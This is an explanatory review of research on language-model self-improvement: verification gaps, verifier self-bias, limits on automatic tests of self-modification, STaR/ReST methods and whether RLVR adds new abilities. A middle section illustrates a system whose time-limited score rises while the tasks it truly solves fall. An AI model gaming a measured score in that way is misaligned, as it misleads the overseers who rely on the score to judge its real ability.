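Filtering reduces variance by discarding erratic answers, and also pulls the model towards $\theta_c$. The reduction in variance can matter more early on, but Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to $\theta_c$ from any starting point if the number of accepted samples keeps growing.

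Suppose there is one coefficient, its true value is 10, and the verifier's center is 11. If each round halves the model's distance from 11, and sampling noise is negligible, its error develops as follows:

| Starting estimate | Initial error | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

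The same verifier improves a poor model, briefly improves a fairly good one before making it worse, and worsens the best one from the start. An unbiased verifier would bring all three to zero error. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model reaches $\theta_c$ but does not change $\theta_c$ itself.

The verifier in this theory is external. If the model verified its own answers, with $\theta_c$ equal to its current estimate, the filter would remove high and low answers equally and leave the estimate unchanged on average. Language models can avoid this problem because they may judge answers by a different process from the one they use to write them, but linear regression has no equivalent.

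Yi and colleagues also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. On a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), its best score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its filtering added information that was not in the generator's original training data. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator plateaued early or got worse.

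Their result on news summaries is harder to explain by bias. The filter selected summaries by the same measure used in the final evaluation, word overlap with human-written references, but performance still leveled off within 15 rounds.

A self-improvement loop can level off even when the verifier is exactly right. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that knows the true coefficients and accepts answers within $\delta$ of the correct value. Tightening $\delta$ can still increase the final error, because it leaves fewer samples and changes which questions they cover. If the model's answers vary little, most of those that pass are for questions it already handles well, so training on them teaches it little. More randomness helps up to a point, because some answers to harder questions then land near the correct value by chance.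 The analogous mistake with a language model would be to combine a strict answer key with a very low sampling temperature.

For repeated rounds they prove a bound with two parts. Let $\sigma$ be the scale of the randomness in the answers, $d$ the number of coefficients and $m$ the number of answers generated per round. When $\delta/\sigma$ is small enough, and the model's starting error is not too large, the expected squared error after $T$ rounds is at most

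$$\left(\tfrac{2}{9}(\delta/\sigma)^4\right)^T\times(\text{initial squared error})\;+\;\text{a term of order }\frac{d\,\delta\sigma}{m}.$$

If $\delta$ is half of $\sigma$, and that is small enough for the theorem to apply, each round cuts the inherited part of the bound to 1/72 of its previous size. The rest of the bound is sampling noise, which more rounds don't remove.

In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a broader class of models. If every round uses the same number $n_0$ of accepted samples, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the model remains short of the best achievable reward by some constant times $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, no matter how many rounds it trains for. Halving that shortfall takes four times as many samples per round. If the number of samples grows from round to round, the model can approach the best achievable reward. In their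 experiments on image denoising and school mathematics, increasing the number of samples over time worked better than keeping it constant.

A plateau therefore doesn't show that the gap has closed. The quick saturation that Song and colleagues observed could come from shared errors, lost variety or too few samples, and each has a different remedy. Increasing the sample size is a simple first check. If accuracy starts rising again, the verifier wasn't the only limit.

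### A test that can refer to itself

A verifier can also judge proposed changes to an AI system, such as a code patch or a new set of weights. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every true improvement and reject every other change for all programs.

For any given test, the proof constructs a program that the test classifies wrongly. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a replacement counts as better if it halts and outputs 1. The proposed replacement runs the test on its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. If the test accepts the replacement, the change brings no improvement, and if the test rejects it, a real improvement is lost. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

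As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. They extend it to a search procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any. The limit also applies to randomized tests with an error rate of at most one third. A bad proposal still exists when the test is hidden, though it is harder to find.

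The limit disappears if a test only has to avoid approving bad changes or only has to avoid missing good ones, since rejecting everything achieves the first and accepting everything the second. A more useful test accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code. This test never approves a bad change but misses infinitely many real improvements.

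Time limits also remove it. If the test runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most $T$ steps, it can check them all and find any improvement, though only as measured within those $T$ steps. The self-referring program no longer works, because running the whole test inside itself takes more than $T$ steps.

But the score within a time limit can rise while the total number of tasks solved correctly falls. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly, all too slowly to count. Each update makes one solution fast enough and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program solves correctly at any speed has dropped from 10 to 5. This can happen without self-reference or deliberate cheating, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

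This second result is more relevant in practice because real training loops already have time limits and finite lists of candidates. The impossibility theorem rules out a test that works perfectly on every possible program. It doesn't imply that a useful test will fail often, and it doesn't cover tests that consult a person.

### Finding solutions faster and accepting new ones

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that can look alike on a benchmark. A system may find acceptable solutions more often, or it may become able to solve tasks for which no solution could have passed before. The paper calls the set of tasks with at least one permitted, acceptable solution the system's "frontier".

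Lu illustrates the difference with a small program-repair task. A program combines eight true-or-false inputs through a tree of seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, and the repair agent changes gates until the program matches a hidden target. If the agent can edit all seven gates, it can reach $3^7=2{,}187$ targets. Trying candidates blindly takes an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier. When the verifier also returns an input on which the candidate fails, and the agent skips other candidates that fail on that input, the average drops to 10.42, but the set of reachable targets stays the same.

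If the agent may edit only the four gates next to the inputs, it can reach just 81 targets, whatever search method it uses. For example, it cannot reach the target that is true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. The final gate is fixed as AND, so the program outputs true only if both halves of the tree do. But when the last four inputs are all false, their half outputs false whichever gates the agent chooses, so the program wrongly outputs false even if the first four are all true. Letting the agent edit the final gate removes this obstacle.

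More generally, Lu proves that a system's newly solvable tasks stay inside the old frontier unless there is a change in what the verifier accepts or in the information and actions the system may use. The proof is elementary, and the experiment used explicit search procedures with no neural network, so the result gives no bound on how much a language model can improve. A frontier can also be enormous. Lean already accepts any valid proof written in its language, including proofs nobody has found, so a model could keep solving new problems for a long time without a change to its verifier.

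## Measurements of the gap in existing models

In late 2024, Song and colleagues measured the gap under self-verification for seven families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They chose base models, which have only learned to predict text, because the further training that companies usually do before release may already include some self-improvement, which would distort the measurement.

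Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and graded each answer once. Song and colleagues compared three ways of grading:

- In multiple choice, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" straight away. The score is the probability of "Correct" relative to "Incorrect".
- In written grading, the model first justifies its judgment briefly, then gives a verdict or a mark out of ten.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners go on to the next round. After five rounds, one answer in 32 remains.

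### School mathematics

These results are for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The multiple-choice filter keeps the top fifth of the answers to each problem, and the written filter keeps answers with a score of at least 8.

| Model size | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap, multiple choice (points) | Gap, written mark (points) | Relative gap, written mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
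| 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32B | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The relative gap in the last column allows for how much room a model has left to improve. If $q(x)$ is accuracy on problem $x$ before filtering and $q'(x)$ is accuracy afterwards, then

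$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{q'(x)-q(x)}{1-q(x)}\right].$$

Going from 50% to 60% on a problem counts as 20%, and so does going from 90% to 92%.

With written marks, the relative gap grows with pretraining compute. At this cutoff, the dip at 7B is the only exception within any model family on GSM8K. Song and colleagues conjecture that the gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

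The gap in points shows no such trend, and from 4B upwards it stays at about two points. Larger models removed a larger share of their errors but did not gain more points of accuracy than smaller ones. The guaranteed improvement from a round of training depends on the gap in points. The relative gap is also very sensitive to problems that a model nearly always solves, since a fall from 99% to 98% counts as −100%.

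Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. But in their full results, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3 to 5 points with three of the four multiple-choice cutoffs, and Llama-2 7B had small positive gaps with almost every method. With written grading, though, all three gained less than one point.

The grading method can change the sign of the gap. Multiple choice lowered the 14B model's accuracy by 5.6 points, while written marks raised it by 1.7. The methods also make different mistakes, so combining them can help. For Qwen-2 1.5B, multiple choice alone gave a gap of 5.3 points and written marks alone gave 2.8, but keeping only the answers that passed both gave 7.7.

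These figures are probably a little optimistic. Song and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best cutoffs and reported results for those, which a model in a closed loop could not do. The best cutoffs were similar across most models, so developers could find one on a small model and reuse it, but Song and colleagues do not expect it to work for other tasks.

### Sudoku and trivia

Sudoku solutions are easier to check than to find, but that alone does not give every model a large gap. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models benefited much from filtering. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. Llama-3.1 70B improved from 1.7% to about 7%. Qwen-2 7B gained nothing. Llama-2 70B had a negative gap equal in size to its accuracy, which means the filter rejected essentially every correct grid.

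Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many worked examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku, so smaller models never learned to check a grid. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

On trivia, models of every size showed almost no gap. The Qwen-2 models' accuracy on 3,610 factual questions ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%, but filtering never raised it by more than 0.8 percentage points. Many models from other families had slightly negative gaps. The proposed reason is that recognizing the right answer requires knowing the same fact as producing it. Lu and colleagues later found a similar pattern across nine sets of tasks, with larger gains from verification in mathematics and logic than in tasks that rely on knowledge.

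### Models that already check their work

The upward trend in the relative gap may not apply to more recent models. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the study on models trained to follow instructions, the trend disappeared in two of three model families, and the third family had only three models.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 base and further-trained models in 2025. Self-verification gave smaller gains than checking by a different model, and its gains were minimal for two families trained to reason at length, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models. Such training made models better at solving problems but reduced the gain from self-verification in both Qwen families that they compared before and after it.

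Their explanation is that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If checking has already improved the answer, a second check has less to improve. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is bad at checking, or that it already checked its work while answering.

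However, counting phrases doesn't show that the checks caught any errors. Lu and colleagues also found that reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which would reduce the gap whether or not the models had checked anything earlier.

### Judging another model's answers

In cross-verification, one model generates the answers and another grades them. Song and colleagues tested this within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. For a given generator, the gap was larger when the verifier had more pretraining. It was smaller when the generator had more pretraining and the verifier stayed the same, because the generator's errors were harder to detect. A weaker model grading a stronger one did not always produce a positive gap.

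*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that the verifiers struggled mainly to detect errors. Most accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and this rate depended only mildly on the generator's ability. Error detection depended on it more, because stronger generators make fewer simple calculation mistakes and more subtle reasoning errors, which are harder to notice.

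Models from 2026 still misjudge many difficult proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 expert-marked proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and 62%. If half the proofs in a pool were valid, keeping only those the model accepted would raise the valid share to 75% with GPT-5.5 and 61% with Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, the stricter judge, would therefore have the larger generation–verification gap.

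Models rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation of the error, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%. They had selected proofs on which a smaller verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so models would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

On 31 problems that appeared in both the proving and judging tests, models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Proving ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with a combined score for accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones, partly because the best prover, GPT-5.5, rejected many valid proofs over minor omissions.

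None of this shows how well a model judges its own proofs. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when another model's solutions resembled their own, which suggests that models have particular trouble catching their own errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this directly with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

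All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. When the models judged only their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because 79% of the errors came back in the same or a compatible form. Asking for a narrower observation worked somewhat better. The model identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This withdrew 24% of the mistaken approvals, but also 12% of the correct ones.

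Medical images are a hard case for self-verification. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general image questions.

Knowing who wrote an answer can introduce a separate bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs labeled as another model's. This bias seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no sign that the four models it tested resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program had confirmed the corrections were right.

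### Facts that a model has partly learned

Song and colleagues' trivia result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models often recognize facts they can't produce. To control what the models had seen, Davidson's team invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The training data contained no questions.

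After each pass through the training sentences, the models had to supply the missing answer, confirm a correct one and reject a false one. Verification improved before generation in every model, and in the smallest Phi-4 model generation never fully caught up. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the two abilities diverged or converged.

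The order reversed when the models forgot the invented facts. When Davidson and colleagues continued training them on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off, higher in the larger models.

After training on sentences that replaced a fact's old answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. The training data did not include any statement that the old answer was now wrong. A model can therefore keep accepting an outdated answer after it has stopped generating it, in which case filtering would let that answer through.

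Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, using stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They assumed that the web covers the stock market most thoroughly and lottery numbers least, and recent events better than old ones. Models could neither produce nor verify facts with little coverage, could verify but not produce facts with more, and could do both for facts with the most. Across the three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the correct values and judged correctly 73% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. More reasoning barely changed how many facts either model could produce.

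Tests on a weekly song chart gave some evidence that outdated answers persist in these models too. When judging which song held a chart position in a given week, the models were worse at rejecting a song that held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from that week's top ten.

In part of their analysis, Davidson and colleagues subtract generation accuracy from verification accuracy. For Nano, the smallest GPT 5.4 model, this difference is far from the generation–verification gap. Nano produced almost no correct values, partly because it often refused to answer, and judged 39% of statements correctly, so the difference was 39 points, the largest of the six models they compared. But random guessing would have judged 50% of statements correctly. Nano accepted 49% of true statements and 71% of false ones, so using it to filter an even mix of the two would lower the share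 of true statements from 50% to 41%, a gap of −9 points.

### Why the two studies of facts disagree

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models in the earlier trivia test had already seen the facts often enough for generation and verification to converge. This is hard to reconcile with the models' scores, since none answered even half the questions correctly. Generation and verification could still have converged overall if each model knew some facts well, had barely seen others, and had partly learned very few. Neither study measured how often the trivia facts appeared in training, so this explanation is a guess.

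The source of the wrong answers probably matters more. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. In a self-improvement loop, the model produces the wrong answers itself, and it often marks them correct for the same reason it produced them.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and accepted 12% of the altered ones. If it also accepted only 12% of its own wrong scores, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it accepted 70% of them, close to the average in the medical study, accuracy would rise only to 53%. A model could therefore verify supplied answers well even if its gap under self-verification was almost zero.

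The studies also differed in their models and methods. Song and colleagues used base models and, for trivia, only multiple-choice grading, while Davidson and colleagues used instruction-trained models that reasoned before grading. A more direct comparison would have the partly trained models grade their own guesses about the invented facts. Davidson and colleagues define a measure for this but leave self-improvement to later work.

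### From a gap to a training result

A gap measured before training doesn't determine how much the model will gain from training. Song and colleagues tested this by running the full self-improvement loop on GSM8K with written verdicts, using four Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. The gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. On harder competition problems, this took about four rounds.

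A larger initial gap did not make the self-improvement loop last longer. For the 7B model, the gap started at about 7 points with multiple-choice verification and about 4 with written verdicts, but the multiple-choice gap was almost gone after one round. Multiple choice had sharply raised or lowered accuracy on individual problems, while written verdicts had improved it slightly on most of them.

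After the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models exceeded their original accuracy plus the gap, which is more than filtering alone could explain. Song and colleagues traced the extra improvement to formatting by scoring the answers in two ways, first counting correct answers only in the required format and then counting them anywhere in the text. The difference between the two scores vanished after one round, which suggests that the models had learned to use the required format. Someone who compared only accuracy before and after training would have mistaken this for better reasoning.

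Measuring the gap before training avoids that error, but formatting can still affect the measurement. When grading, the model was instructed to mark an answer wrong if it lacked the required closing phrase. A filter could therefore raise the strict score partly by selecting answers for their formatting rather than their mathematics.

As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, repeated training made the models' answers less varied, and pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B model with each of two fixed verifiers, an answer key and the 72B model. Pass@k at large $k$ fell only with the 72B model as verifier. This is probably because an imperfect verifier, even a much larger model, lets the model being trained settle on wrong answers to some problems.

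Training can also improve the verifier, and a measurement made before training can't capture that improvement. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternated between training a small Qwen2.5 model to solve problems and training it to check its own solutions. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.2% to 22.7% and beat training on solutions alone.

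## Training experiments with known answers

In the simplest training experiments, researchers use known correct answers as the verifier. A wrong final answer almost never passes this check, so the gap is large whenever a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If improvement stops anyway, something other than a small gap must be the cause.

### STaR

Many datasets pair questions with final answers, but few include the reasoning that connects them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write the missing reasoning itself. Their "Self-Taught Reasoner" works as follows:

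1. The model sees a question after a few worked examples. It writes out its reasoning (a "rationale") and then a final answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, the program keeps the rationale.
3. If not, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale reaches that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
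4. The original pretrained model trains on everything kept in this round. Starting from the original each time limits overfitting.
5. The newly trained model writes the next set of rationales, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the model trains only on problems it has already solved, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger. These figures come from the best round, so they are slightly optimistic. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds,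 and hints added only 0.6 points.

The most striking gains were in addition. GPT-J started with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums right overall. Without hints, it usually had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training data, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums of those lengths.

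But the answer key checks only the final answer. On a five-choice question, a random guess is right one time in five. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 300 questions out of 1,000 and guesses on the rest. About 140 of the guesses will also pass, so nearly a third of the training data will contain bad reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, the lucky guesses would outnumber the sound rationales. Zelikman and colleagues left this as an open problem. They also found that sampling with more randomness made it worse, and that on addition problems the model's written working eventually became meaningless.

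### Three successors

Three methods from 2023 varied the recipe:

| Method | Verifier | Model trained in each round | Useful rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Answer key, plus hints | The original | 16 on addition, 36 on school mathematics |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Answer key and a check of the calculations | The original | One, the only round tried |
| ReST | Reward model trained on human preferences | The latest | Two by reward, one by human ratings |
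| ReST-EM | Answer key or unit tests | The original | Three in mathematics, one in programming |

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning on GSM8K. They first trained LLaMA models on human solutions, then had each model write 100 solutions to every training question. They kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations and trained the original model on these and the human solutions. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7B model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13B model, but the 33B model stayed at about 54.5%.

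The 33B model's solutions lacked variety. About 89 of its 100 solutions per question were correct, compared with 53 for the 7B model, but they contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations, while the 7B model's contained about five. Sampling more helped only as far as it produced new approaches. When Yuan and colleagues pooled distinct solutions from several models, the 7B model reached 49.3%.

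Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied the loop to translation, which has no answer key. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many translations and a reward model scores them. In several "Improve" steps, the model then trains on the translations that score above a cutoff, which rises with each step. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after a second, but human ratings were highest after a single Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to the reward model becoming less reliable as the translations grew less like those it had learned to score.

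*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) returned to problems with checkable answers. Its method, ReST-EM, alternates between rejection sampling and fine-tuning, and is named after expectation–maximization, a statistical method that also alternates between two steps. The researchers dropped STaR's hints because in early tests the hints produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

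Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models, sampling 32 solutions per problem for competition mathematics and 64 for programming. Accuracy rose by about six points in both subjects, and by slightly more for the larger model. When they trained on one solution per question for the same 5,000 or so mathematics questions, models learned better from their own solutions than from human ones.

In mathematics, the larger model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. In programming, accuracy fell in the second round, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising and the unit tests were as strict as before. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only 2,342 training problems. Sampling the same number of solutions in each round may also have contributed.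 Yang and colleagues show in a simple model that the best use of a fixed budget is to increase the data by a constant factor each round, because later rounds partly correct early errors but no rounds remain to correct late ones.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

These methods are now mostly of historical interest, since much of the field has moved to RLVR. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, and *SmolTulu* (2024) traces the wider line of work back to STaR. Developers have since used RLVR at scale to train released models such as DeepSeek-R1.

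Zelikman and colleagues had already described STaR as an approximate form of reinforcement learning in which wrong answers have no effect. RLVR also makes wrong answers less likely, and it samples from the current model throughout training instead of once per round. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the training weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

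If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of about $+1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the problem contributes nothing to training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers include a right one. RLVR therefore has the same difficulty with unsolved problems that led Zelikman and colleagues to use hints.

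### Whether RLVR adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k with $k$ as high as 1,024 to find out which problems a model could solve at all. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

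These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, in percent:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls if training helps with moderately hard problems and hurts on very hard ones. Suppose a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is about 10% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 falls to 61%.

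Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. The original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with repeated sampling. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. A model distilled from a stronger model's reasoning beat its original at every $k$, which shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

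They conclude that RLVR only makes a model's existing reasoning more reliable. Part of their evidence is that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

Their table also suggests that much of the lost coverage came from training too long. In the first 150 steps, held-out pass@1 rose by 15 points and pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300, accuracy on the training problems rose another 16 points, but held-out pass@1 rose only 3 and pass@256 fell by more than 4. When Yue and colleagues tried five other training algorithms, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 on these problems. This is evidence that training need not reduce coverage, but it doesn't show that training increases it.

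*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why variety shrinks. It finds that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind, pass@128 got much worse, so the theory leaves out something important.

### Lucky answers and longer training

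One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and finds that RLVR helps at every $k$ by this measure.

Luck probably explains only part of the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of those problems, and for five out of six of the hardest competition problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes every unit test. But the sample was small, and finding one sound solution per problem doesn't show how many of the other right answers were lucky.

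The original model does not always catch up. Singh and colleagues' trained PaLM 2 model stayed ahead at every $k$ they plotted. They trained for only a few rounds, which may have preserved more variety.

Another reply is that the runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged training can find strategies that the original model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling. This seems to contradict the table above, where longer training reduced coverage, but ProRL did more than extend an ordinary run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also on prolonged training, describes a run whose programming score dropped sharply when training continued unchanged. To restore progress, the researchers periodically reset the optimizer and the reference model, an earlier copy of the model. Training penalizes the model for moving away from this copy.

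Even so, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL stalled after thousands of steps, and that performance sometimes declined. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, addresses the missing signal by sampling more answers per problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of 256 answers will contain at least one right answer, compared with 8% of groups of eight. Yue and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the same kind when they went from 8 to 32 answers.

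*The Invisible Leash* (2025) mostly agreed with Yue and colleagues, concluding that current RLVR mainly preserves the original model's coverage. It also noted the counterargument that this pattern appears only in subjects where the original model was already well trained. If so, mathematics and programming are poor places to look for new abilities.

### Results from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separates the problems a model becomes able to solve during training from those it can no longer solve. The researchers took problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during training. The model solved some of them, including some from a held-out benchmark, even though overall pass@256 can fall at the same time.

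This test alone may overstate the gain. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing in all of its first 256 attempts. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 without any training. The comparison therefore needs a fresh set of attempts by the original model. A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by comparing pass@256 on whole benchmarks. Training only on problems with no right answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's, while training on problems that the model already solved frequently could lower it substantially.

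*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the view that it matters a great deal when a model loses the ability to solve some problems during training. It tests a method that protects problems the model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing them. Average accuracy does not show such losses, so the paper recommends reporting how many problems a model could solve before training but not after.

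Other experiments test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks in which a model adds and removes items in data structures. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed adding and removing. Training on mixed sequences improved performance on them, and it worked about as well for single operations as training on those directly. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model generalized better to unfamiliar combinations if it had learned the individual skills before reinforcement learning. A model that had instead started by imitating complete solutions did better on familiar kinds of problem.

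Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that require combining several steps. Some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After training on a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, they improved substantially under reinforcement learning.

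This threshold can be sharp. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model performs each step perfectly but chooses the right next step only one time in ten. It completes one attempt in 100,000, so groups of eight attempts almost never contain a success. If a few examples raise its rate of correct choices to one in two, it completes one attempt in 32, and 22% of groups contain a success.

### What would count as a new ability

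A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so a new ability can't be defined as producing solutions that the original model had no chance of producing. Qu therefore asks whether correct solutions are common enough to find with a realistic number of samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the boundary has moved if the trained model can solve problems that the original model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

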